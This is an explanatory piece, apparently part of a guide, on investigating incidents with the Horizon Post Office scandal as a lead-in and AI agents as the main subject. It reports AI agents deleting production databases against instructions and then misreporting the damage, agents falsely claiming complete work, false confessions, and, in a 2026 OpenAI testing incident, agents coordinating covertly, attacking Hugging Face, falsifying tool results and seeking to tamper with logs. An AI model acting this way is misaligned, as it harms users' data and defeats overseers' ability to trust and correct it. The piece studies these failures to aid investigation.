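In the Horizon cases, the accused people were right to dispute the records. Horizon is the accounting system used in British post offices. Subpostmasters, who ran the branches, were held responsible when it showed money missing from a branch. Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation* reports that courts wrongly convicted hundreds of them over shortfalls caused by errors in Horizon. Many went to prison, and thousands lost their livelihoods.

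Step 2 would have exposed the weakness in these prosecutions. Horizon would show a shortfall whether a subpostmaster had taken money or the software had counted the same delivery of cash twice, so investigators could not tell from the figure which had happened.

A system can be accurate nearly all the time even when a large share of the accusations based on it are false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in any month one branch in 1,000 has a false shortfall and one in 1,000 has a theft. The software's records are correct for 99.9% of branches, but about half the shortfalls it reports are false. Investigators who examine only the branches with shortfalls are therefore looking at the cases where the software is most likely to have failed.

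To decide between theft and a software error, a court needed records from outside the branch accounts. Fujitsu, which built and ran Horizon, held most of them. When Alan Bates and more than 500 other subpostmasters sued the Post Office, computer experts for both sides examined Fujitsu's fault records. These were good evidence because Fujitsu's engineers had written them to keep the system running, not to help anyone accused of theft.

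In December 2019 the High Court ruled that bugs in Horizon had caused shortfalls in branch accounts. One bug left a screen open after a user had confirmed a delivery of cash, and each further press of the key recorded the delivery again. The court also found that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge. A Horizon entry under a subpostmaster's name therefore did not prove that the subpostmaster had made it. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and many more have since been overturned.

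English law had made such errors hard to challenge. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, anyone who relied on computer evidence had to show that the system was working properly. Parliament repealed the section, with effect from 2000, after the Law Commission concluded that it served "no useful purpose", according to the Law Gazette. Since then, courts have presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary.

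The presumption is *rebuttable*, so a defendant can challenge it. Mason (2025), in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, notes that it concerns whether the computer was working "at the material time". A defendant therefore needs evidence about a particular system on a particular day, and the accusing organisation may be the only one that has it. A subpostmaster with a printout had little to question, unlike a defendant who can cross-examine a witness about a mistake.

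The government reopened the question in January 2025 with a Ministry of Justice call for evidence, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), which closed that April. In September 2026 the ministry's page still showed no government response, so the presumption appears to remain in force. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* argues that reform is urgent and notes that a fault in the courts service's own software had caused evidence to be lost or overwritten.

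The Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, wants organisations to disclose their systems' technical standards and performance, according to Computer Weekly. Disclosure would help with step 3 because a defendant could at least find out about the system's known errors.

Anyone writing a new rule also has to specify which evidence it covers. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on AI in criminal justice, proposes separating evidence that software produces from digital recordings of human action. For example, security camera footage of someone opening a till is a recording, while a shortfall calculated from thousands of transactions is evidence produced by software. The distinction is useful, but many records combine both. Horizon recorded the keys people pressed and calculated a balance from them, and either the recording or the calculation could be wrong.

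### Bias in the investigator

The source investigators read first can shape how they read the next one. An investigator who starts with the log may judge each witness by how well they agree with it, while one who starts with a vivid account may look through the log for entries that fit. Both may believe they are comparing two sources when they are using one to interpret the other.

Two investigators can split the work, one starting with the records and the other with the accounts, and each can write down their conclusions before they talk. Someone working alone can still do step 2 properly by writing out the entries each explanation predicts before opening the log. It also helps to write down what would change the investigator's mind, which in the database case might be a warning in another log.

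TAIC, New Zealand's accident commission, has its investigators weigh competing theories and brings in staff who have not worked on the case for their "fresh minds". Its commissioners then test the analysis again and can order further work. If the evidence doesn't allow a definite finding, they state how probable they think the finding is. These precautions are sensible, but a newcomer who hears the team's theory before seeing the evidence may be swayed by it.

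Mock accidents can test an investigation because the organisers know what happened. The roboticist Alan Winfield and his colleagues ran several for the research project RoboTIPS. Salvini and Jirotka (2024), in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, describe one in which volunteers acted out an accident involving a wearable robotic frame. Other volunteers interviewed the witnesses and the person who had the accident, then considered their testimony alongside data from the robot's *ethical black box*, a recorder similar to an aircraft's flight recorder.

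In the project's pilot inquiry, the investigators correctly worked out the robot's part in the accident, according to RoboTIPS. This is encouraging, but one success can't show how much the recorder contributed. Researchers could test this by giving the same accident to several teams, some with the recorder's data and some without. They could also give some teams the data before the interviews and others afterwards, to measure whether the order affects their findings.

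*Hindsight bias* is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable than it was. It is hard to avoid in an incident inquiry, since everyone involved knows how the story ended. The best protection is to keep what happened apart from what people could have known at the time. The Vincennes inquiry did this for the captain's decision to fire:

| Question | What the inquiry found |
|---|---|
| What was the aircraft doing? | Climbing normally inside its air corridor |
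| What did the operators' consoles show? | A steadily increasing altitude |
| What did the captain hear? | An F-14 was approaching, descending and gaining speed |
| What could he see for himself? | Its position on a large display that could not show altitude in real time |
| How long did he have? | About 3 minutes 40 seconds from first learning of a possible threat |

The inquiry, in which the navy was judging its own officers, concluded that the captain had acted prudently on the information he had. His decision looks incomprehensible if we consider only the top row of the table, but almost inevitable if we consider only what he heard. Relying only on what he heard is also risky, because an inquiry that stops there may excuse everyone who passed on a mistake.

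The second row shows what a quick check would have revealed. General George Crist, who had ordered the inquiry, wrote in his endorsement of the report that the captain's air-warfare adviser could have seen the increasing altitude on the console in front of him. The adviser had decided early on that the aircraft was an F-14, and said he had no reason to doubt his colleagues. Crist thought the adviser's performance left "room for question", but still supported the captain's decision.

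The database investigator should treat the operator in the same way. The operator had only a box on a screen to go by when approving the agent's request. The approval looks careless now that the database is gone, but the investigator has to find out what the box displayed before judging the operator.

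## Questioning an AI agent about its own actions

Like the operator, the AI agent in the database case can answer questions. An investigator can also ask it the same question twenty times from the same starting point, which nobody can do with a person. But the agent's answers don't come from a memory of the night the way a witness's do, so investigators need to treat them differently.

### Where a self-report comes from

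A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, choosing each one to follow the text it has already received or written. This text is the model's *context*, which for an agent includes its earlier tool calls and their results. When someone asks the agent why it deleted a file, the question becomes part of the context and the model writes an answer that fits that context. The model doesn't look anything up unless it makes another tool call.

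The transcript records the text the model wrote but not the calculations that produced it. A model that rereads the text will repeat much of the same calculation, so in principle it might recover some information about its earlier processing. But it can also write a convincing explanation without that information, because its training text contains many examples of people explaining their mistakes.

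The answer also depends on where the investigator asks:

| Session | What the model has to go on | What its answer is worth |
|---|---|---|
| The original session | The transcript, plus everything anyone has typed since the incident | May point to useful details, but earlier questions affect later answers |
| A fresh session with the transcript | A copy of the transcript, without the later conversation | A reading of the transcript, which a person or another model could also give |
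| A fresh session without the transcript | The question and the model's general training | A guess, useful mainly for comparison |

Investigators may gain less than they expect from questioning the original session instead of a fresh one. A fresh session that runs the same version of the model with the complete context has the same text to work from, except that some of the hidden reasoning may be missing. The original session may also contain an hour of angry messages from the user, which could affect its answers. Some scaffolds replace the earlier part of a long session with a summary to save space, so the agent answers questions about its own actions from that summary.

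A fresh session without the transcript is a good control because it has no information about the incident. If the original session answers "I acted too quickly and should have asked first", and most fresh sessions give the same answer, the explanation probably came from the question and the model's training, and investigators can learn very little about the incident from it.

### The Replit deletion

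In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs an online community for software entrepreneurs, reported that an AI agent had deleted his company's database. The agent was part of Replit, a service that writes software from a customer's description, and Lemkin had told it not to change any code without permission. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes an admission, apparently from the agent, of "a catastrophic error of judgement".

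The agent also told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state, was impossible in this case. Lemkin then found that the rollback worked. According to Fortune (2025), he thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options.

People who lie about an accident usually play down the damage, but this agent exaggerated it, so an investigator can't assume an agent's admission is reliable just because it is embarrassing. A customer who believed the false statement might also have stopped trying to recover the data.

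Lemkin could have found evidence against the agent's claim in Replit's introductory guide. The technology news site The Stack found that the guide says a rollback reverses database changes. However, the guide refers to the development environment, where customers build and test their software, and the agent had deleted data from the production database, which was in live use. The guide was a good reason to doubt the agent, but Lemkin had to try the rollback to find out whether it would work.

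He also asked the agent to rate the severity of its actions on a 100-point scale. The agent had no standard for choosing a score, so the number only looks like a measurement. Asking how many records it had deleted would have been more useful, because investigators could check the answer against a backup.

### The PocketOS confession

In April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software car rental firms use to manage bookings. The company's founder, Jer Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was working in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a problem with login credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a *volume*, a block of storage at the hosting company Railway. The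 volume held the live data.

Crane asked the agent why it had done this. It replied with a list of its failings, which Crane published as "the agent on the record, in writing". Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gave Railway's side. Using both accounts, an investigator can test the confession one claim at a time:

| Claim in the confession | Evidence | Result |
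|---|---|---|
| The agent deleted a database volume | Crane and Railway both published the command | Supported |
| The deletion was irreversible | Railway recovered the database, though customers could not undo such a deletion themselves | Contradicted |
| The agent broke a rule against destructive git commands | The command went to Railway and did not use git, a program that tracks versions of code | Contradicted, on the wording of the rule |
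| It did not read Railway's documentation | The agent's tool calls would show any page it opened | Unresolved until someone checks them |
| It guessed that the deletion would affect only staging | Any reasoning the agent wrote before the command | Unresolved until someone checks it |

The agent applied the git rule by analogy, arguing that deleting a database was far worse than the commands the rule named. This is a reasonable argument about how an agent should behave, but it isn't evidence that the agent had considered the rule beforehand and ignored it. The model could have written the whole list afterward by comparing its instructions with its actions.

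According to Crane, the agent had searched for an access token, which works like a password, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it could also delete volumes. The confession mentions neither the search nor the token. An investigator who took it as complete might recommend that the agent guess less often, without recommending that the token be removed from the file.

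Crane and Railway also disagree about the token. Crane writes that every Railway token has full powers, whereas Abdelwahab says that narrower ones existed but the process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. Each company has an interest in its own version, and the settings in Railway's system at the time would be better evidence than either account.

### Reports of finished work

Both agents were answering a user who already knew something had gone wrong. Self-reports are also unreliable when an agent says it has finished a job.

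In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models five file-review tasks, such as checking the security of a billing service. Each model tried each task 20 times, except for three tasks that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused, for a total of 1,140 runs. The researchers instructed the agents to explain how they had scoped the review, without pressuring them to hide anything. The files were short enough to fit in each model's context.

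The researchers counted a file as opened if the agent received even one line that appeared nowhere else. By this generous standard, the agents still left at least one file unopened in 774 runs, or 67.9%. Their final reports described those runs as follows:

| Final report on an incomplete review | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed that the review was complete | 409 | 52.8% |
| Did not disclose the gap | 213 | 27.5% |
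| Admitted the gap | 152 | 19.6% |

Taking the first two rows together, 80.4% of the incomplete reviews were misleading. The figure ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. Agents claimed a complete review 775 times but opened every file in only 366 runs, so at most 366 of those claims (47%) could have been true.

These agents already had their own tool call records in context, so giving a model its transcript doesn't ensure that it will report the contents accurately. An investigator who starts a fresh session with the transcript faces the same risk.

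The false claims also hid defects that the researchers had planted in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, while agents that had opened every file missed 32.4%.

When an agent delegates work to sub-agents, its report may be second-hand. In a separate experiment with six models, Smyth and colleagues required delegation in half the runs and prohibited it in the rest. Agents that had to delegate were more likely to open every file. But when their reviews were incomplete, they failed to disclose this in 83% to 100% of reports, depending on the model. If a main agent says that a sub-agent checked something, the investigator needs the sub-agent's transcript.

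These rates shouldn't be applied to all agent work. The researchers made the tasks demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims, and they refined the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus. Another language model classified the reports. The researchers didn't question the agents afterwards, so nobody knows whether asking "Which files did you not open?" would have produced better answers.

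Smyth and colleagues cite an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions from ordinary use, in which inaccurate self-reports made up about 23% of the episodes of misaligned behaviour. They also cite a 2025 investigation of a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model by the research group Transluce as evidence that agents report actions they never took.

### Whether the written reasoning shows the cause

A chain of thought has an advantage over a later explanation because the model wrote it before anyone started asking questions, but it may still leave out what produced the action. Researchers can test for this by adding a hint to a question and checking whether a model that changes its answer mentions the hint. Smyth and colleagues cite work by Miles Turpin and colleagues in 2023 and Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic in 2025 in which explanations omitted what had driven the answer.

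More recent work looks at when a model settles on an action. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b navigate a small maze described in text, where it had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They cut the model's reasoning short at many points and forced it to choose one of four moves, which showed the move it favoured at each stage.

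The model gave the move it eventually made an average probability of 0.35 during the first tenth of its reasoning and 0.92 during the last quarter. In the typical decision, its preference stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. In 752 of the 753 decisions where the researchers found an explicit statement of the choice, the preference had settled before the model wrote that statement, typically 523 words or word fragments earlier.

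An investigator who finds "so I will delete it" in a transcript therefore shouldn't assume that the model decided at that sentence. The model's preference may have settled before it wrote the reasons leading up to it. However, the researchers could identify the settling point only in hindsight, as the last time the preference changed, and the preference could still have changed after that point.

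The model's written reasoning affected what it did. When Okcu and colleagues transplanted reasoning from another decision, the model's forced choice tended to follow the transplanted text. An investigator can therefore treat a chain of thought as evidence of what influenced an action, without assuming that it lists every influence.

*Introspection* means that a model reports on its internal state through some access to that state, not just by inferring it from the text. Okcu and colleagues didn't test for this directly, but they compared the model's answers about the maze with its behaviour. In three failures they examined, the model chose to walk into a wall even though it correctly reported, when asked in a separate run, that the path was blocked. An investigator might question a copy of an agent in much the same way.

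Three examples can't show how common this is, so the researchers also used the model's internal values to estimate what it knew. They then measured the *belief-action gap*, which is how much worse the model's move was than the best move available given that knowledge, according to preferences they had inferred from its earlier choices. In the 2,465 decisions where they could read the state of the maze correctly from the model's internal values, reasoning reduced the average gap from 0.514, when they forced a move before any reasoning, to 0.288.

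Part of that gap may come from the method. The researchers' estimate of the model's preferences predicted only 45.2% of its moves in new situations after reasoning, and the experiment used one fairly small model in one maze. The distinction is still useful in an interview, because an agent may correctly answer that a database was live without having taken that into account when it issued the command.

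### Leading questions and false confessions

A leading question can alter a human witness's memory. An AI agent may have no memory of the incident apart from its context, and the question becomes part of that context. An investigator who asks "Why did you delete the database without approval?" is telling the agent that it deleted the database and that nobody had approved this. The agent's answer also becomes part of the context, so an agent that has confessed may base later explanations on the confession.

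Models are also prone to *sycophancy*, the tendency to repeat views the user has expressed. A model may therefore accept a user's accusation even when the transcript contains evidence against it.

*False confessions* are easiest to measure when researchers know what a model has and hasn't learned to do. *Did you lie?* (2026) questioned three models about four traits that nobody had trained them to have, with 40 questions on each trait:

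| Trait | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing citations | 8 of 40 | 1 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Concern for animal welfare | 8 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Optimism in certain contexts | 8 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Self-promotion | 7 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 1 of 40 |

Llama falsely confessed in 31 of 160 answers (19%), and the two Qwen models did so in 5 of 320 (less than 2%). These figures may overstate the problem, because a model can have a habit that nobody deliberately trained into it. For example, many language models invent citations, so some of the confessions in the first row could be true. The questions were also about general habits, whereas an incident investigator asks about a specific action at a specific time.

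The difference between the models is the more useful result, because it means an investigator can't apply a rate measured on one model to another and has to test the agent involved in the incident. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) describes a suitable design. The researchers decide in advance how a tool will fail, so they know exactly what the agent observed and can compare its report with that. For example, an agent whose browser timed out has no basis for saying it checked the page.

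An investigator could test an agent's confession to an unapproved deletion by asking about an earlier deletion that the operator had certainly approved. If the agent also confesses to making that one without approval, its confession to the later deletion is very weak evidence.

### Training models to report honestly

Developers can try to make self-reports more reliable through training. In November 2025, Anthropic published a comparison of methods for getting truthful answers from models that make statements they believe to be false. The best methods included prompts that encourage honesty and further training on general examples that discourage deception.

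Adding an honesty prompt takes no extra work, so it seems worth trying in some of the sessions. But the aim of this research is a model that is truthful to the best of its own knowledge. If a model has no access to what caused its action, making it more honest won't reveal the cause. It might at least answer "I don't know" more often, which would be better than a fluent guess.

Training can also cause false reports. Smyth and colleagues suggest that a model may score higher for claiming to have finished than for admitting a gap if the grader reads only the final message. They didn't test this explanation, but OpenAI gave a similar one for o3's false claims, saying that its graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful.

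OpenAI responded by training the model on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, but 93.6% of their reports on incomplete reviews in the file-review experiment were still misleading. The training clearly didn't solve the problem, though it may have helped, since nobody tested the same models without it. OpenAI has also experimented with having a model add a separate "confession" to its answer and rewarding the confession only for honesty. This removes the reward for hiding a failure, but a model can confess only to failures it recognises.

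### Why it is still worth asking

An investigator can use a self-report to decide where to look, even without giving it any weight as evidence. In a transcript thousands of lines long, a few good leads can save a day's work. The PocketOS agent, for example, mentioned a credential mismatch, a rule and some unread documentation. Each is worth searching for in the transcript, whether or not the agent was right about its reasons.

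Admissions of incomplete work can help in the same way. In the file-review experiment, agents that admitted a gap missed 76.8% of the planted defects, more than any other group, but the user knew the review was incomplete. An investigator who reads "I did not open the configuration files" can check that quickly.

Questions about what the agent did or received, such as "What did the server return?", are better than questions about why it acted, because the investigator can find the answers in a record. The cause of an action may not appear anywhere, so an investigator who asks "Why did you do it?" at all should ask it last and file the answer as a hypothesis.

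### An interview protocol for agents

1. Save the session before typing anything. Copy the transcript, the memory files, the model version and the settings, since every question changes the session.
2. Disconnect the agent from live systems. Abdelwahab warns that an agent that has made a mistake tends to keep going, and may make things worse while trying to fix it. A question about a deleted database could prompt it to try a repair that overwrites evidence.
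3. Start a fresh session from the saved copy for each opening question. Ask neutrally, for example "List the events between 02:00 and 03:00 in order."
4. Vary the wording across sessions. Include a few leading questions on purpose, some of which assume the opposite of the others. With a human witness this would spoil the account, but the investigator can discard a copied session afterwards.
5. Require a pointer to a log entry for each claim, and accept "no entry" as an answer.
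6. Open each entry and read it. The agent may have invented the pointer, or the entry may not support the claim.
7. Ask the same questions in sessions without the transcript, as a control.
8. Keep every session and report the counts, including the dull ones. An investigator who runs forty sessions and publishes one confession has misled the reader.

Agreement across forty sessions is weaker evidence than agreement among forty independent witnesses, because the sessions all come from one model reading the same material and can share the same mistake. Rewording a question shows how much the answer depends on the phrasing, but an answer that stays the same can still be wrong.

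In the invented database case, suppose the platform handles approvals itself and doesn't tell the model when the operator clicks. Then the agent's original confession that it acted without approval can't have come from anything it observed about the click. The investigator starts 40 fresh sessions from the saved copy and gives each both logs, with their original timestamps.

| Opening question | Sessions | Said that no approval came before the deletion |
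|---|---|---|
| "List the events between 02:00 and 03:00 in order, with a log entry for each." | 20 | 4 (20%) |
| "Why did you delete the database without approval?" | 20 | 17 (85%) |

If the wording made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large less than once in 10,000 attempts. By the corrected clocks, the approval came at least 12 seconds before the deletion, so the order given in all 21 sessions is wrong.

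The pointers help explain why. In all four neutral sessions, the agent cited the raw times of 02:30:00 and 02:30:30, so it made the same mistake as the operator did after reading the logs. In five of the 17 accusatory sessions, it cited those same times, and in the other twelve it cited no entry related to approval. In those twelve, the agent appears to have relied on the question for its claim that there was no approval.

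The other 16 neutral sessions don't prove that the agent had permission. Their answers about the order of events could come only from the logs, so they add no further evidence, and the time of the agent's command is still unknown.

In six of the neutral sessions, the agent points out a new detail, a line in the transcript where the server returned a job number after accepting the deletion command. The investigator confirms that the number is there and can now search the server's other records for the job's start time.

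## Rebuilding an AI agent's actions from incomplete logs

The database investigator can use the job number to check the agent's transcript against the server's other records. This check is necessary because parts of a transcript can be missing or false. Outside researchers ran into both problems on a much larger scale in the summer of 2026.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of computer security tasks. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, but some found they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public.

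OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found and how complete their evidence was.

| Visit | Transcripts | Message board entries | What the investigators could conclude |
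|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | About 150,000, then 1.2 million | Nothing with confidence |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | 1.2 million | How agents reasoned about ethics and what kinds of message they sent, but not how sophisticated their coordination was |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | Who wrote and read which messages, how the joint projects developed, and that some transcripts contained false entries |

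OpenAI had chosen the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. This over-represented agents that attacked, so the transcripts can't show what share of all agents did. For the third visit, OpenAI searched for the message board's location and supplied the 1,196 matching transcripts from 7 to 13 July, some of which the investigators already had.

The larger collection still left out most of the agents in the experiment, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands and most never found the board. METR reports that over 90% of one group of 533 agents quickly joined the attack, but this group included only agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began.

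The investigators also learned from the extra transcripts that PHASEONE, a word in many messages, was a name, usually for an agent that assigned much of the work. They had taken it for a stage in a joint project.

The explanation of the agents' likely motive also changed. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* had described the goal as stealing test solutions. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how ExploitGym's automated scorer worked, since many already believed their own tasks were impossible. This explanation is better informed, but it rests largely on the agents' written reasoning, which may omit some of what influenced them.

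### Measuring what the transcripts captured

On the second visit, the investigators tested the collection by looking for the agents that had written 100 random messages from the board. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators found the writers of only three. OpenAI later searched more thoroughly and found six, which shows that a failed search doesn't prove a transcript is missing. OpenAI then tried to trace about 300 attack messages, succeeded with 25% of them, and estimated that the collection held roughly 30% of the activity.

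The investigators repeated the test on the third visit with the larger collection and another 100 messages:

| Result | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the exact action | 93 |
| Found the likely agent but not the action | 6 |
| Found no agent | 1 |

Most of the six messages came from transcripts that ended too early or had lost a stretch when the agent's container, its closed-off working environment, was reset to an earlier state. One agent also lost its own memory of the missing stretch. It later came across its messages on the board and wrote that it didn't remember sending them. METR's detailed breakdown of the six adds up to seven, so METR may have counted one message twice.

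So the collection included the likely writers of 99 of the 100 messages. A different sample would have given a slightly different number, and a *confidence interval* shows how far off 99% might be. The simplest formula, *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives an upper limit of almost 101%, which is impossible. The Wilson interval works better for shares close to 100%:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

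Here *p* is the share found, *n* is the sample size, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With *p* = 0.99 and *n* = 100, the interval runs from about 94.5% to 99.8%. For the 93 messages matched to an exact action (*p* = 0.93), it runs from about 86% to 97%.

METR concludes that the agents in its collection were responsible for "well over 95%" of the relevant activity on the board. This claim is slightly stronger than the sample alone supports, because the interval starts below 95%. METR also estimates that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of the activity, which fits the sample well. A separate calculation suggested that resets had erased 3% to 4% of what the agents did after finding the board, which is also consistent with the sample.

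A bigger sample would narrow these intervals but leave the same gaps. The messages all came from one board, so they can't show what agents did without posting or what they sent elsewhere. OpenAI estimates that this board held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication through the package store, but METR did not check that figure carefully. Agents also shared files through outside services. If anyone deleted a message before OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, the sample could not include it.

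The test also counts messages rather than agents. The board held about 63,000 messages, not counting files. If an agent wrote 20 of them, a random sample of 100 would have about a 3% chance of including any of that agent's messages. The investigators could therefore have missed an agent that posted little but did something serious.

### Estimating the missing times

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI told the investigators it did not have time to reconstruct these, so the investigators estimated them from occasions when an agent had happened to see the real time, for example by asking its computer for the date.

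They used linear interpolation, as air accident investigators do, but counted transcript entries because they had no clock running between the known times. Suppose entry 200 is timed at 10:00:00 and entry 240 at 10:10:00. Entry 210 is a quarter of the way between them, which puts it at 10:02:30.

This method treats every entry as if it took equally long. If the agent spent nine of those ten minutes waiting for a single command at entry 201, entry 210 would have come at about 10:09:14, nearly seven minutes later than estimated.

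The investigators tested the method about 139,000 times by hiding a known time, estimating it from the others, and comparing the two. The median error was about 12 seconds. Nine in ten estimates were within about a minute of the actual time and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours.

These results probably overstate the method's accuracy. Known times tend to cluster, so the hidden time usually had others close by. Actions far from any known time are harder to place, and the check rarely covered them. METR warns that some of these estimates may be wrong by hours.

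The investigators therefore asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions. In ten cases an agent had seen the time, and the investigators' times were right to within a few seconds. Their estimates for the other ten were right to within a few minutes. OpenAI's times are a useful check because they did not depend on the investigators' method, but ten good estimates are still compatible with a failure rate as high as 26%.

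The estimated times are accurate enough to show how the attack grew from day to day, but not to reliably show which of two agents acted first when the estimates are only a minute apart. One false entry appeared to predate the message board, and METR suspects that the time was wrong, the transcript was out of order, or the entry was not false.

### Checking against records the agent could not change

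About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified tool results. METR saw only small, obvious tests, but its search missed several cases that the investigators found by other means, so the true share is probably higher.

Careful falsification might leave no evidence in the transcript. METR argues that if any agent had managed this, there would also be cases between the crude tests and perfect deception, and METR found none. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on a search that is known to miss things.

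Investigators need to compare the transcript with a record the agent could not write to, because rereading the transcript more closely won't solve this problem. For example, Hugging Face reported that it cut off the agents' access on 13 July, and METR's analysis of the transcripts is consistent with that. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face also counted about 17,600 automated actions in its own analysis. Investigators could test both sets of records by matching those actions to the tool calls in the transcripts.

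However, agents can sometimes tamper with records held by another company. The agents ran code on some of Hugging Face's servers, so they may have been able to alter logs stored there. They could also have altered the message board, because they had gained administrator rights over the system that ran it by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the board. METR thinks they probably didn't change much, since it saw only failed attempts to edit or delete messages and the agents had little reason to try. But it had no transcripts from the period when they gained those rights.

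### AI systems as analysts

The investigators could not read 1,300 transcripts themselves in six days, because many ran to millions of words or word fragments. They gave most of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which used about $400,000 in credits supplied by OpenAI. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators ran 12 searches across the whole collection, each for a different kind of behaviour, but didn't have time to read much of the analysis from three of them.

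The analysts made mistakes that took a while to notice. One analyst left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten examples, but only three to six were genuine.

One search found that at least 20% of agents had shown clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier searches of the same agents, using looser criteria, had put the figure at around 50%. Either number could mislead readers if quoted without its definition.

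METR also found the analysts too ready to accept an agent's own view of what it was doing. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description. The analyst's summary did not make clear that the agent was being deceptive. The investigators had a second analyst review the case, and it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the submission.

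This is especially worrying because GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack. METR saw no sign that its analysts were lying, but says it might not have noticed if they were. Critics discussing the report online called this unacceptable if models might cover for each other, and asked whether another developer's model could have done the work.

The risk varies between findings. A text search can establish when an agent first mentioned the board, and anyone can repeat the search. Deciding whether the agent meant to deceive someone takes judgement, and a sympathetic analyst could err in the same direction hundreds of times.

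An investigator can measure some of these errors by mixing known cases into the material. If an AI analyst finds 40 of 50 planted cases, its success rate is 80%. If it also finds 80 real cases, the best estimate of the total number of real cases is 80 / 0.8 = 100, assuming that the real cases are as easy to find as the planted ones and that none of the 80 is a false alarm. It would also help to have people read randomly selected passages instead of only the ones an analyst recommends.

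### Working without the main model

In July METR had proposed what outside investigators of serious AI incidents should be able to do. The Decoder's summary of the proposal makes it possible to compare it with what the investigators had at OpenAI:

| Access METR proposed | Access during the investigation |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
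| Read complete transcripts | About 1,300, with the full reasoning but some stretches missing |
| Interview staff | Nine researchers, in some depth |
| Search the training data for similar behaviour | None; how the behaviour arose in training was outside the agreed scope |
| Retrain with parts of the data removed, to see what changes | None, for the same reason |

OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model after the incident, and told the investigators that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This may have been a sensible precaution, but it meant that nobody could test an explanation by changing one condition and running the agents again. ExploitGym's developers say that about 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible to complete as intended, and METR thinks this drove agents to look for ways to cheat. An obvious test of that explanation would have been to run the same model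 on tasks that could all be solved.

Critics also objected that OpenAI had chosen the dates and questions, which left out earlier incidents in training and a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. Some thought METR should have refused to take part on these terms. Defenders replied that OpenAI had invited the investigators back twice and given them far more data, and that the alternative was to rely on the company's own account.

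The defenders are more convincing about what happened on the message board, because the capture test shows that the investigators eventually saw most of it. But the critics are right that the report can't establish what in the agents' training made them inclined to help their peers, although it can establish that they wrote about doing so before they joined the attack.

### Matching reported actions with intercepted ones

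The Hugging Face investigators had to work with whatever records existed. A company can avoid some of their difficulties by recording an agent's actions twice, once through the agent and once through separate software.

In *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, Vispute and Kadam (2026) propose a system in which the agent keeps a structured account of each step, including its intention, the tool it used and what it concluded. Other programs intercept its tool calls and shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) and monitor files for changes. The agent can read the resulting logs but has no permission to change them. After the session, another program compares the agent's account with these logs.

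Investigators have to compare individual entries, because totals can hide errors. Suppose an agent reports 48 tool calls and the interceptor logs 50. The totals differ by only two, but if only 45 calls match, the agent left out five and reported three that never took place. Investigators also need to check each call's inputs. Vispute and Kadam describe an agent that reported searching in Montreal when its command named Ashburn, a different region.

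They would combine the results into a score between 0 and 1 for each session. The score is useful for choosing which sessions to examine first, but it can mislead an incident investigator. A session could score 0.98 because 49 of its 50 calls matched, even if the missing call deleted the database.

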